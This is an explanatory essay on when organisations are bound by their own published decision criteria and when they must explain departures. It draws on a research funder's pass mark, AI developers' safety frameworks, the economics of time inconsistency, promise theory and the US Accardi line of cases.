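# Whether organisations must follow their own published decision criteria, and when they must explain departures

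## What published decision criteria are, and what counts as departing from them

Published decision criteria are the tests an organisation has publicly said it will apply when making a given kind of decision. For example, a research council announces the score at which it will fund an application, a drug regulator sets out the evidence it expects before approving a product, and a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) lists the test results that would hold back the release of a model. People plan around these criteria. An applicant who expects to score 60 may not apply if the pass mark is 70.

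When an organisation's decision differs from what its published criteria would lead a reader to expect, the usual complaint is that it broke its own rules. It may have done so, but it may instead have used a discretion it had reserved for itself or recently changed the text, or the text may never have amounted to a rule. Whether anyone can do something about the decision depends on which of these happened and on what sort of document contains the criteria.

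### Kinds of text

A regulation is a rule that an agency makes under powers from the legislature, and it has the force of law. *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms* (2022), a study in the Yale Law Journal, explains that a US agency must ordinarily let the public comment on a proposed regulation before issuing it. A regulation can bind the agency that made it. Under *Good guidance practices* (2019), in the Code of Federal Regulations, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of food and medicines, must put the date of issue on every guidance document and identify any earlier document that the new one replaces.

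Guidance is a document in which an agency explains how it expects to use its discretion. It does not go through the procedure that gives a regulation the force of law. For example, an FDA paper on what a company should include in an application for approval is guidance. The Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, makes the same distinction between regulations and policy statements, and warns that they can be difficult to tell apart in practice.

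The FDA says that its guidance represents its "current thinking" and binds neither the agency nor the public. But under the Code of Federal Regulations, FDA employees may depart from guidance only with "appropriate justification and supervisory concurrence". Such guidance constrains the official who handles the file, even though it gives outsiders no enforceable right. *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms* draws on manuals, litigation papers and interviews from three US agencies, which deal with job discrimination, workplace safety and immigration. Officials at all three thought that guidance had to bind frontline staff if the agency was to act consistently. This is evidence of practice at only three agencies, and US courts disagree about how far an agency may bind its own staff in this way.

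A contract term is a promise that one party can enforce because both agreed to it. If a funder's award letter provides for a second payment within 30 days of a progress report, the grant holder can claim the money on day 31. A public promise also has definite content, but the organisation makes it to the public, and no particular person has bargained for it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish protocols for evaluating and reducing severe risks from their models, and that four more have joined since.

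The last category is statements of aspiration, which give a direction but no test. When announcing a new funding strategy, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research funder, said it wanted its institutes' funding policies to "promote broad distribution and geographic balance of funding" (NIH, 2025), an aim that no single award could contravene.

A document's title is a poor guide to which kind it is, since one document often contains several kinds. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google states that it assesses a new frontier model for critical capabilities before first releasing it outside the company, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. Elsewhere it states that it "may" run certain tests more often and "may" change its approach. The reader has to check the verb in each sentence. FDA guidance is easier in this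 respect, because the agency may not use "shall" or "must" in it except to describe an existing legal requirement. Companies have no such rule, and much of their text is in the plain present tense ("we conduct", "we apply"). In *Silent Revision*, a study of how AI developers revise their safety documents, Zhu (2026) counts these sentences as commitments of the strongest kind, on the ground that policy documents normally express standing commitments that way. This reading is sensible, though a company's lawyers might well contest it.

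### One set of facts, four descriptions

A departure is a decision that the criteria in force at the time did not allow. Suppose a research funder publishes a pass mark of 70 out of 100, then funds an application that scored 66 and rejects one that scored 74. We can't tell whether either decision was a departure without the funder's exact words, because "a pass mark of 70" can mean several things.

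| The published sentence | Funding the 66 | Rejecting the 74 |
|---|---|---|
| "We fund no application that scores below 70." | Departure | Allowed: a 70 makes an applicant eligible and no more |
| "We fund every application that scores 70 or above." | Allowed: the sentence does not cover lower scores | Departure |
| "We fund every application that scores 70 or above, and no others." | Departure | Departure |
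| "We normally fund applications that score 70 or above." | Depends on whether the case was out of the ordinary | Depends on whether the case was out of the ordinary |

About half of the institutes, centres and offices at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) used to set "paylines", cutoffs based on expert reviewers' scores. Applications inside the payline were funded, "though not in all instances", and those outside it could still be funded in special cases. NIH concedes that researchers occasionally found this confusing. Because of these exceptions, a rejected applicant could not prove that an institute had departed from its criteria just by pointing to a score inside the payline. In November 2025, NIH announced that its institutes would stop relying on paylines from the January 2026 funding round.

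Now take the strict wording in the third row, under which both of the invented funder's decisions look wrong, and vary the surrounding facts.

If the text contains nothing else and the funder did not change it before 15 June, both decisions are departures. The applicant with 74 lost a grant she was due under the criteria. The award to the applicant with 66 hurt whoever would otherwise have received the money, and that person may never find out. The funder may have had excellent grounds for both decisions, and those grounds matter when somebody asks for an explanation, but the decisions are still departures.

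Suppose instead that the text had a further clause allowing the director to fund an application scoring 65 to 69 if it concerns a neglected disease, and to refuse one that duplicates work the funder already supports, provided she records her reasons before the decision. The application that scored 66 concerned a neglected disease, the one that scored 74 duplicated work the funder already supported, and the director signed a note of her reasons on 14 June. Both decisions are then exceptions. They fall outside the usual test, but the published text permits them, so the funder has followed its criteria. The permission applies only if its conditions are met, so the award would be a departure if the score had been 64, if a junior officer had signed the note, or if the director had written it in July.

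An organisation that amends its criteria and then applies the new version has not departed from them. Suppose a funder has a published pass mark of 70, and on 15 June it funds a junior researcher's proposal that scored 66 and rejects a professor's that scored 74. If the funder had published new pass marks on 1 June, 65 for applicants within five years of their doctorate and 75 for everyone else, both decisions would follow the criteria in force. If it published them on 20 June, both decisions would still be departures, because an amendment governs only later decisions unless it provides otherwise. Even with the 1 June amendment, the professor may still feel cheated if she wrote her proposal in April expecting a pass mark of 70. Her complaint would be about whether the funder could change the criteria in the middle of a round without notice or reasons.

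Announcing that new criteria are coming does not amend the current ones. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which contains its safety thresholds. Until a new version takes effect, OpenAI's decisions are still measured against the old one.

The hardest case to judge is one in which the organisation leaves the text unchanged but announces a new reading of it after the decision. On 1 July, after complaints, the funder says that "score" has always meant the score after correction for harsh and lenient reviewers, so the 66 was really a 71 and the 74 a 69. If that is true, the funder did not depart from its criteria. The claim is more credible if the published words could bear that meaning on 15 June, if the funder corrected scores in earlier rounds, and if the corrected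 figures were already in the file when it decided. If someone first calculated the 71 and the 69 on 30 June, the funder decided on some other basis and adopted this reading later.

Rules on corporate ethics codes show why these categories should be kept separate. US public companies must make disclosures about the codes that cover their senior officers, and the rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, treats an amendment to the code and a waiver from it as separate events. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates those companies, defines a waiver as the company's approval of a material departure from the code. It also recognises an "implicit waiver", which Mondaq's *disclosure of codes of ethics for senior officers* describes as the company's failure to act within a reasonable time after an executive officer learns of a material departure. A "waiver"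 in this sense need not be an exception, because if the code has no clause that permits one, the board has approved a departure. The implicit waiver also rules out the common defence that the organisation never decided anything and a subordinate just made a mistake.

### Five questions, in order

The answer to each of these questions affects the next, and most confused arguments about broken criteria arise because people start with the third or fourth.

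1. What status does the text have? This settles whether anyone outside the organisation has a right to hold it to its words. A regulation and a web page headed "How we choose" could both contain the number 70.

2. What did the text require on the day of the decision? The answer depends on the version then in force, which can be hard to find. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve AI developers' safety frameworks and found nine files that developers had replaced at the same web address or under the same version label, with changed wording and no new identifier. Two readers could hold different documents with the same name. Developers' own accounts of their revisions do not fill the gap: across the revisions that Zhu traced, they failed to identify 64% of material changes on a strict standard and 30% on a lenient one. A language model did the first round of coding and no second person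 coded independently, so the percentages are provisional. The nine replaced files do not depend on that coding. Anyone who expects a dispute should keep a dated copy; Zhu had to take fourteen files from the Internet Archive, a public store of old web pages.

3. Was the decision a departure, an exception, or the result of an amendment? The evidence lies in dates, signatures and the file. An observer who knows only the scores cannot answer.

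4. Did the organisation owe reasons, and did it give adequate ones? It can owe them without having departed from anything, as the funder's director did under the exception clause. Under a "comply or explain" rule, an organisation either follows a code or publishes its reasons for not doing so. A departure is then permissible in itself, and the whole dispute is about the explanation.

5. Who may decide the matter, and with what consequence? A person who thinks that an FDA employee has treated guidance as a binding requirement complains to the employee's supervisor, then to the next supervisor up, and can go on to an ombudsman. A court may have stronger powers, but even a win there might bring the applicant with 74 only a fresh decision and no grant.

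None of the five concerns whether 70 was a sensible pass mark. An organisation can follow bad criteria faithfully, and it can do some good by departing from them.

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer publishes which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and who decides. Twelve developers had one by December 2025, according to METR. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the usual structure as "if-then". The developer first asks whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. If it has, the developer asks whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough for further training or release. OpenAI's framework has two such levels. A model at "High" needs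 robust safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" also needs them during development. The developer writes the threshold, runs the tests and judges the result. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had concluded that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed there. Google likewise makes release depend on its own assessment that the remaining risk is acceptable, and acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

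This makes the last two questions hard. Anyone can compare 66 with 70, but a framework rarely gives outsiders a number to compare. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks and found commitments so vague that it is difficult to determine whether a company has kept them. Some frameworks also allow alternatives to their own criteria. Google's recommends a level of security for models that cross certain thresholds, or whatever security Google "otherwise" assesses as adequate. A developer that uses such an alternative can claim that it has followed its framework and has no departure to explain. There is also no rejected applicant to challenge the decision, since the risk of a premature release falls on the public at large.

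An outside body could carry out a compliance review to decide whether a developer followed its own published criteria, without assessing whether those criteria were good enough. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for such reviews and notes that two developers, Anthropic and G42, had committed to commissioning them. They are not yet routine, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, describes outside assessments of compliance as limited, partly because public information is scarce and no standardised external audits exist. Even where a statute requires compliance, as California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* does of large developers, the developer writes the criteria and holds most of the evidence on whether it met them.

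## Arguments for and against holding an organisation to its own criteria

Many published criteria have no legal force, so a critic of a departure has to explain why the organisation should have followed them anyway. The arguments come from legal philosophy, ethics and economics. Some are reasons to follow the criteria, while others are only reasons to explain a departure. Several concern the state in particular and are much weaker when applied to a company.

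### People who planned around the criteria

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that a ruler can issue many commands and still fail to make law. He described eight ways this can happen, such as keeping the rules secret or changing them so often that nobody can plan by them. The last is a mismatch between the announced rules and how officials apply them. Fuller thought that government and citizen had a kind of bargain, in which the government tells people which rules to follow and thereby assures them that it will judge them by those rules. If officials judge them by something else, people have little reason to consult the rules.

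Suppose the research funder with the pass mark of 70 had promised to fund every application that reached it. An applicant who spent four months on a proposal because of that promise has wasted that time if the funder rejects her 74 on some unpublished ground. Under Fuller's argument, the funder may still raise the mark, provided it announces the change first and does not do so too often. Fuller also treated most of his eight requirements as matters of degree, so one stray decision in a thousand does not ruin a system of rules.

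The argument fits a tax office better than a company. A tax office can punish people who ignore its rules, so it owes them accurate rules. A company that publishes its tests for releasing a product usually demands nothing of the public in return. In the 1969 edition of his book, Fuller contrasted law with managerial direction, in which a superior tells subordinates how to serve the superior's purposes. A manager who tells an employee to skip a standing procedure does not betray that employee's trust. A company's release procedure is closer to managerial direction than to a tax code. But some companies do govern outsiders. An online marketplace that publishes its grounds for expelling sellers, and does expel some, is in much the same position as the tax office.

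In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon explained the duty to keep promises without relying on the state or any other institution. His principle of loss prevention applies when someone has intentionally or negligently led another person to expect something, and has good reason to think she will suffer a significant loss if it does not happen. He must then take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, and a timely warning may be enough. The principle of fidelity is stricter. It applies when one person deliberately assures another that he will do something, knows that she wants the assurance, and both of them understand this. He must then do it, not just warn her that he won't, unless she releases him or he has some special justification.

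What an organisation owes therefore depends largely on whether its published criteria merely create an expectation or give an assurance. "We normally fund applications that score 70 or above" creates an expectation. If the funder changes its practice, it owes applicants notice, and perhaps compensation for wasted work. "We will not release this product until it passes the following test", addressed to people who are worried about the product, looks like an assurance. Scanlon's reasoning does not depend on the power to punish, so it applies to a company as much as to a ministry.

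Scanlon's account is hard to apply to a promise made to the public at large, because the duties he describes are owed to the people whose expectations someone has raised. When AI companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish protocols for severe risks, the host governments presumably wanted that assurance and received it. Someone who had never heard of the summit received no such assurance. If a company's departure endangers him, his complaint is about the danger, and would be the same if the company had promised nothing. It is also unclear who could release a company from a promise to everybody.

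### Like cases and stated reasons

The applicant with 74 has a different complaint if the funder gave money to somebody else with 74, and she can make it even if she never read the criteria. A 2005 decision of the English Court of Appeal, discussed in *The Coherence of the Doctrine of Legitimate Expectations* (2014), illustrates this. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, refused asylum to an Iraqi Kurd on the ground that he could safely move to the Kurdish autonomous zone. It had a policy of not refusing people on that ground, but it had not publicised the policy and he did not know about it. The court held that the refusal violated his legitimate expectation, the English legal term for an expectation that a public body creates by a promise, policy or practice and that courts will protect. Equal treatment can explain the result, because other applicants in his position were entitled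 to the benefit of the policy, but Scanlon's principles cannot, because he had expected nothing and relied on nothing. Some legal scholars think the court went too far in protecting an expectation that the man never had.

Equal treatment is a limited argument for holding an organisation to its criteria, because it permits different outcomes where the official can publicly defend a relevant difference between the cases. In practice, this often means the organisation only has to explain its decision. If the funder can point to a real difference between the two applications that scored 74, the complaint fails. An organisation can also treat everyone equally while departing from its criteria every time. If the funder rejects every application that scored 74, it has misled all the applicants without favouring any of them.

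The argument from equality applies to companies mainly where they have promised equal treatment, because they have no general duty to treat like cases alike. A shop may give one customer a discount and refuse it to the next, as long as it does not break a specific law such as a ban on racial discrimination. A company deciding whether to release a single product may also have no comparable case to be consistent with.

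Frederick Schauer's argument about reasons carries over more easily. Schauer observes in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009) that a reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. If a woman says she is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast, she implies that she will carry one whenever rain is forecast. A court that gives a reason is likewise "presumptively committed" to following it in later cases. Schauer compares this to promising, since people reasonably rely on the reasons they hear. So if the funder's director rejects an application because it duplicates existing work, she has given herself a reason to reject the next one that does. Published criteria go further, because they state the general reason before any case arises.

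The commitment is only presumptive, so the director can treat the next case differently if she explains how it differs. Even courts sometimes ignore their own reasons. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce private agreements that barred people from buying homes because of their race. The Court reasoned that enforcement by a court turns private discrimination into an act of the state. As Schauer points out, the Court was unwilling to apply that reasoning in later cases about wills, contracts and trespass, where it would have had very wide effects.

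Schauer also notes that a court may give the narrowest reason it can, or none, if it knows its words will commit it. Organisations that must explain their departures will probably do the same. For example, a director who fears being held to her reasons in the next application will write that she decided "in all the circumstances", which commits her to nothing.

### Why a promise to pause is hard to keep

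Economists used to object to binding a decision-maker in advance because someone with discretion can do whatever a good rule would prescribe, and can choose something better if circumstances change. According to Fischer (1988), this apparent superiority of discretion weakened the case for rules in monetary policy until 1977. That year, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott published one of the two articles that won them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics.

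The objection overlooks that people act on what they expect the decision-maker to do. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, and it could discourage people from doing so by refusing to build dams and levees. But once the houses are there, protecting them is the best course. People foresee this, so they build the houses, and the government then builds the levees. Each decision is right when the government makes it, but the result is worse than if it could have committed in advance to not protecting the houses.

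Their general version has two periods, where *S* is the welfare of society, *x*₁ is what people do in the first period and *π*₂ is the government's policy in the second. By the second period, *x*₁ is in the past, so the government considers only how *π*₂ will affect *S* from then on. A government choosing the best plan at the outset would also count the effect of *π*₂ on *x*₁, because people foresee the policy and adjust to it. The two calculations agree only if *x*₁ does not respond to *π*₂, or if the response makes no difference to *S*. Otherwise the best plan stops being the best choice when the time comes to carry it out, a problem economists call time inconsistency. The problem does not require bad motives, and Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that it arises even in a society of identical households, where nobody's goals conflict.

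Suppose a firm promises to pause work on a product if tests reveal a certain danger. People believe the promise, which is immediately worth 8 to the firm because customers sign up and regulators leave it alone. The tests then reveal the danger. Pausing would cost the firm 10 but spare outsiders a loss of 30.

| | Pause | Carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the firm has already earned | 8 | 8 |
| Cost to the firm of pausing | −10 | 0 |
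| Firm's total | −2 | 8 |
| Effect on outsiders | 0 | −30 |
| Everyone's total | −2 | −22 |

The 8 appears in both columns, so it cannot affect the choice. If nothing binds the firm, it carries on, which leaves it 10 better off and outsiders 30 worse off than if it had paused.

The firm will follow its criteria only if it expects to lose more than 10 by departing from them. A penalty that is certain must therefore exceed 10. If the firm has only a one-in-four chance of being caught and punished, the penalty must exceed 40. If the firm also expects lost trust to reduce its later business by 6, the expected penalty need only exceed 4.

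Unlike Kydland and Prescott's government, which departs from its plan even though it wants what is best for society, this firm departs because the loss of 30 falls on other people. If it counted that loss as its own, it would pause even without a promise. Reputation is an unreliable safeguard here because customers who like the product may keep buying it while the harm falls on people who were never customers. Time inconsistency can still affect firms, however, and Kydland and Prescott mention work by Kydland in which the same paradox arises for a dominant firm in an oligopoly.

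In this case, a duty to explain works only if somebody is ready to punish a bad explanation. Writing a statement might cost the firm 1, which is less than the 10 it gains by departing, so if nobody reacts to the statement, the firm will depart and explain. But an honest explanation also reveals the departure, which might raise the chance of punishment from one in four to near certainty and so lower the penalty needed to deter the firm from 40 to little more than 10. Whether audiences do punish bad explanations is an empirical question.

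The firm could also avoid its criteria by amending them the day before the decision. Kydland and Prescott advise governments to adopt simple rules, so that departures are obvious, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in an emergency. They suggest, for example, that new rules take effect only after two years. That would be far too long for a fast-moving industry, but a shorter delay between announcing a weaker test and relying on it would serve the same purpose.

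### Whether enforcement discourages publication

An organisation may have reasons to publish criteria voluntarily even if they will bind it. Magill (2009), in *Agency Self-Regulation*, asks why US agencies so often limit their own discretion when no statute, court or president requires it. The heads of an agency may want to control thousands of frontline decisions that they cannot make themselves. They may also want outsiders to rely on a policy, or to make it harder for their successors to reverse. A published rule can help them resist pressure from politicians, because they can reply that the law obliges them to follow it. Extra procedures can also improve the agency's reputation.

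Several of these aims depend on an outside enforcer. US courts will, within limits, make an agency follow its own regulations while they are in force, a rule known as the Accardi principle. An agency's promise is therefore more credible when it is written into a regulation. That credibility is limited because the agency can later repeal the regulation, but to do so it must make a new one and defend the change.

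A company has many of the same motives, since its directors also need to control staff and win trust. Magill notes that firms, unlike agencies, face market discipline, but as explained above, that discipline is weak where the harm falls on outsiders. A company that wants people to believe its promise would have to arrange its own enforcement, for example by putting the promise in a contract.

An organisation can have disreputable motives for binding itself, so its choice to do so does not show that others should want it bound. Magill points out that an agency could use binding guidelines to do favours, for instance by promising never to prosecute one group of manufacturers while their competitors remain at risk. A rule meant to constrain the next administration also reduces the power of the voters who elected that administration.

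Enforcement could also discourage organisations from publishing criteria. In 2001, a federal appeals court said it could review the government's refusal to recognise an Indian tribe only because the Department of the Interior had issued criteria it could check the decision against. Other agencies might conclude that it is safer not to issue any. Magill quotes the legal scholar Harold Krent, who warned that agencies might respond to such review by rescinding regulations or rewriting directives. She treats this as a hypothesis and suggests testing it by comparing the Department of Veterans Affairs, whose benefit decisions courts hardly reviewed for long periods, with benefit agencies more exposed to the courts. She does not make the comparison, and she says scholars rarely test the general assumption that agencies respond to judicial control.

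The pause example suggests that enforcement would deter a firm from publishing its promise only if the firm thought it would very probably have to pause. A firm that knows it must keep its promise gains 8 by publishing it and loses 10 if the tests reveal the danger. If the firm puts the chance of that at one in two, it comes out 3 ahead on average and publishes. More generally, if *q* is the chance of having to pause, the promise is worth 8 − 10*q*, which is positive as long as *q* is below 0.8.

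Without enforcement, that firm would have published its criteria and then ignored them. Outsiders lose little when such a promise disappears, and they may gain if they would otherwise have believed it. A firm facing even odds may prefer enforcement. If the public understands its incentives, an enforceable promise is worth 3 to the firm and an unenforceable one earns no trust. The firm prefers an unenforceable promise only if the public is gullible enough to give it trust worth more than 3.

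Criteria that outsiders cannot enforce may still guide staff, and they give critics something to quote. An organisation that fears enforcement may also keep publishing criteria but word them more vaguely. This is harder to prevent than silence, because a legislature can require publication but cannot easily require precision. However, fear of enforcement is unlikely to be the only cause of vagueness. The AI safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 were already hard to check, when little law required developers to follow them.

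### When following the criteria would be a mistake

People write criteria before they know the cases they will cover. Suppose the firm's product includes a repair for a fault in hospital software, and hackers begin to exploit that fault in the week the firm is due to pause. Pausing still spares outsiders a loss of 30, but it now exposes hospital patients to a loss of 50. A firm that paused because its criteria required it would do more harm than good. No argument for following published criteria is strong enough to justify that, and Scanlon's principle of fidelity allows exceptions when there is a special justification.

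Better drafting handles some of these cases. *Rules vs. Discretion*, an explainer from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, points out that a rule can set different responses to different circumstances in advance. The firm could have provided for urgent security repairs. For unforeseen events, the text can include an exception clause like the funder's, with conditions on its use.

A penalty can also leave room for justified departures. If outsiders lose 30 whenever the firm carries on, and the firm must pay that amount as a penalty, it will pause when pausing costs it 10 and carry on when pausing would cost it 45. Both choices minimise the total loss. For this to work, somebody must estimate the outsiders' loss, which is hard when the harm is a small chance of a disaster, and the firm must be able to pay.

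A firm gains by claiming that unforeseen circumstances justify departing from its criteria, so it will make the claim whether or not the situation has changed. Outsiders can reasonably ask for evidence that existed before the decision, and for someone other than the firm to assess it. The people who set the test for a pause did not know which product would fail it or how much money would be at stake, so they had less reason to bend it than those who later find it unsuitable, who know both.

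Public bodies have a further objection. When a legislature gives an official discretion, it expects her to consider each case, and she acts unlawfully if she applies a policy so rigidly that she stops doing so. English lawyers call this fettering. *The Coherence of the Doctrine of Legitimate Expectations* acknowledges the tension between this rule and the protection of expectations. The article quotes a test from another English case of 2005 that largely resolves it, under which a public authority must honour its promise or practice "unless there is a good reason not to". The official starts from the policy, listens to the argument that this case is different, and departs from the policy only for a reason that would satisfy a court. The objection therefore rules out applying criteria mechanically, but it does not justify ignoring them without a reason.

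Companies cannot rely on this objection. No legislature gave the firm in the pause example discretion to exercise on the public's behalf, and companies routinely sign contracts that bind them for years. The firm may still want to decide each case on its merits, but it could have said so in the text, and would then have scored less than 8.

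## How to tell whether a public body is bound by what it published

Courts in the United States and the United Kingdom both hold public bodies to rules they chose to write for themselves. US judges mostly look at what kind of text contains the rule and whom it protects. British judges start from the published policy, whatever its form, and ask whether the body had a good reason for departing from it.

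### The Accardi cases

The US rule is named after Joseph Accardi, an Italian who entered the country without a visa in 1932. He admitted that the government could deport him and asked it to suspend the deportation. Congress had given the Attorney General, the head of the Justice Department, the power to do so. The Attorney General had issued a regulation that required the Board of Immigration Appeals to use its own discretion in such cases, though he appointed its members and could remove them. While Accardi's appeal was before the board, the Attorney General announced that he planned to deport certain "unsavory characters". Accardi alleged that the board's members had received a confidential list of a hundred such people that included his name.

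In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that if the Attorney General had dictated the Board of Immigration Appeals' decision, as alleged, he had done what his own regulation forbade. He could not dictate the decision while that regulation remained in force. The dissenters thought this artificial because the board was part of the Attorney General's own office and suspending a lawful deportation was an act of grace, much like a pardon.

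Accardi won only a chance to prove his allegation and, if he succeeded, a new hearing before the board, but he failed to prove it. The board's members testified that nobody had told them what to decide, and in 1955 the Supreme Court accepted that there had been no list as such and that only one of the five had definitely known the deportation programme covered Accardi. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, pointed out that the Attorney General had plainly made up his mind beforehand and that nobody in the programme had yet obtained final permission to stay. But the majority read the regulation as protecting the board's independence, so the Attorney General's prejudgment did not matter. Anyone relying on the Accardi principle has to identify exactly what the rule prohibited and then prove that it happened.

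Two employment cases extended the principle to officials with almost unlimited power. A statute let the Secretary of State dismiss diplomats "in his absolute discretion", and in 1951 Dean Acheson used it to dismiss John Service, whom the department's own loyalty board had repeatedly cleared. The department's regulations were stricter. Under the 1949 version, a senior official's decision in the employee's favour closed the case. The 1951 version required a decision based on the complete file, and Acheson stated in an affidavit that he had not read the testimony. In *Service v. Dulles* (1957), the Court held the dismissal invalid under either version. Congress had not required Acheson to accept these limits, but it had not prohibited him from doing so, and they bound him "so long as the Regulations remained unchanged". The Court did not decide whether Service deserved dismissal, and sent the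 case back to the lower courts, where he was seeking reinstatement and back pay.

The Secretary of the Interior could have dismissed William Vitarelli, an education specialist whom the department employed in the Palau islands, without giving a reason. Instead the Secretary dismissed him on national security grounds, and a departmental order set out a procedure for such dismissals. In *Vitarelli v. Seaton* (1959), the US Supreme Court found three breaches of that procedure. The written charges left out people and organisations about which officials later questioned him at length. The hearing board was supposed to keep to relevant matters, but the questioning strayed into his views on racial equality and whether he was religious. The department also used information from an informant it had named, without calling that person for cross-examination.

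The Court ordered Vitarelli's reinstatement but left the Secretary free to dismiss him again by lawful means, such as a letter giving no reasons. Four justices thought the department had already done this unintentionally in 1956, when it issued a corrected notice that omitted the reasons. But they agreed that the original dismissal was void because, as Justice Felix Frankfurter explained, an agency must follow the dismissal procedures it adopts.

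*Morton v. Ruiz* (1974) applied the principle to a staff manual. Mr and Mrs Ruiz, who belonged to the Papago people, lived in an Indian community a few miles from their reservation in Arizona. After a strike closed the mine where Mr Ruiz worked, the Bureau of Indian Affairs refused him welfare because its manual restricted it to people living on reservations. The Supreme Court found that Congress had provided the money for people "on or near" reservations. The Bureau might still have been able to narrow the group if funds were short. But the Bureau had also said in its manual that it would publish its eligibility rules, and it had never published this one. That commitment bound the Bureau, so it could not use the unpublished restriction to defeat the couple's claim.

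### Where the principle stops

The Interstate Commerce Commission, which licensed road hauliers, could grant a temporary licence when existing carriers could not meet an urgent need. Its rules required the customer to supply at least eleven items of information, including when it had approached existing carriers and which of them had refused. The Department of Defense, as the customer, supported an application from American Farm Lines but did not give the dates or a complete list of names. The Commission granted the licence anyway, and rival carriers persuaded a lower court to set it aside.

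The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *American Farm Lines v. Black Ball Freight Service* (1970). It held that these rules existed to inform the Commission, not to give important procedural benefits to individuals. An agency may relax rules of that kind unless the complaining party shows "substantial prejudice". The rivals could not show any, since they had filed detailed objections running to 156 printed pages. Justice William Brennan, dissenting with two others, argued that the rules also carried out a national policy of regulating competition between carriers.

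In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), a tax official secretly recorded meetings with a taxpayer suspected of bribery. The Internal Revenue Service's manual required prior approval from the Justice Department, which officials had not properly obtained for some of the meetings. The taxpayer asked the court to exclude those recordings from his trial. The Supreme Court refused because neither the Constitution nor any statute required the approval, and he could not plausibly say that he had relied on the manual or would have behaved differently if the officials had followed it. Another reason was the majority's fear that excluding evidence after every such breach would discourage agencies from writing protective rules at all, which is the worry Harold Krent raised about enforcement.

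Mastrodimos (2023), in *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines*, observes that the Supreme Court has since all but abandoned the doctrine, while lower courts apply it in cases ranging from tax prosecutions to wrongful dismissals. Some of those courts derive it from the constitutional guarantee of due process, and others from the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules and decisions. If it rests on due process, the doctrine mainly protects people against whom the government is taking some action. Thomas Merrill, a legal scholar whom Mastrodimos discusses, suggests instead that regulations bind agencies because they work like statutes, which bind those who enact them. His explanation covers every regulation but is less help to someone relying on a manual.

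### Four things to check

Four features explain most of the results in these decisions, and a reader can check each of them. The Supreme Court has never combined the decisions into a single test.

The first thing to check is the form of the text. A claim is strongest when it rests on a regulation made under statutory power. Relying on an informal text weakens a claim but doesn't necessarily defeat it. Vitarelli won on a departmental order, and the Ruizes won partly on a manual.

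The next step is to look for evidence that the agency meant to bind itself. In Service's case the Court relied on the wording of the regulations and on the department having followed them until the day it dismissed him. It also cited a report in which the department had told Congress that its power was "subject to procedural limitations", and a letter from President Truman asking for safeguards. Statements to a legislature and past practice can therefore be as useful as the text of the rules.

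Words such as "shall" are good evidence that an agency intended to be bound, but courts do not always treat them as decisive. Mastrodimos compares two cases about deadlines that agencies had set for themselves. A regulation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the workplace safety regulator, provided that it "shall" act within a fixed number of days after a hearing. When it missed the deadline for a rule on smoking at work, a federal appeals court in Washington held in 1996 that the deadlines were only goals. The court had already treated the agency's statutory deadlines as optional, and thought it would be odd to be stricter about the agency's own. In 2005 a trial court in the same city held the Environmental Protection Agency to a deadline for proposing controls on vehicle pollution, because the regulation used the word "shall". The agency had argued that the statute left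 the timing to its discretion, but the court, following *Service v. Dulles*, answered that the duty came from the regulation.

Who benefits from the rule also matters. Cross-examination protects the employee whose job is at stake, whereas the Commission's eleven items mainly helped the Commission. Many rules do both, and the answer then depends on how the judge describes their purpose. The pollution deadline is a difficult case because it gave no particular person a procedural right. Mastrodimos thinks enforcing it strains the Supreme Court's decisions, but she defends the result, arguing that a body that both makes and applies rules should not be able to exempt itself.

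The final question is whether the breach made any difference. Accardi did not have to show that an independent board would have let him stay, because the regulation entitled him to the board's independent judgment whatever the result. The rival hauliers did have to show harm. Courts of appeals have tried to distinguish the two situations. In *Leslie v. Attorney General* (2010), an immigration judge had not told a man facing deportation about free legal services, although a regulation required it. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that he did not need to prove harm, because the regulation protected a fundamental right that came from a statute and the Constitution. The court would have required proof of harm for less important rules.

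Suppose the research funder is a US agency that promises in writing to fund every application scoring 70 or above, then rejects the one that scored 74. If the promise is in a regulation, the applicant has a strong case on all four points. If it appears only in a handbook for the funder's staff, her case is doubtful and depends largely on what else the funder has said and done. If her only complaint is that a reviewer submitted his score a day after an internal deadline, a court will probably treat the deadline as a housekeeping rule and dismiss the complaint.

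### Guidance and manuals

Guidance is harder to classify because agencies want people to follow it but not to enforce it in court. Courts have responded in different ways.

The federal appeals court in Washington held in *Massachusetts Fair Share v. Law Enforcement Assistance Administration* (1985), a dispute over a crime prevention grant, that an agency's duty to follow its own rules extends beyond formal regulations. The same court said in *Padula v. Webster* (1987) that the usual test is whether the agency intended the statement to bind it. An agency that prints "this document is not binding" on every page will therefore usually defeat a claim, even if its staff treat the document as law.

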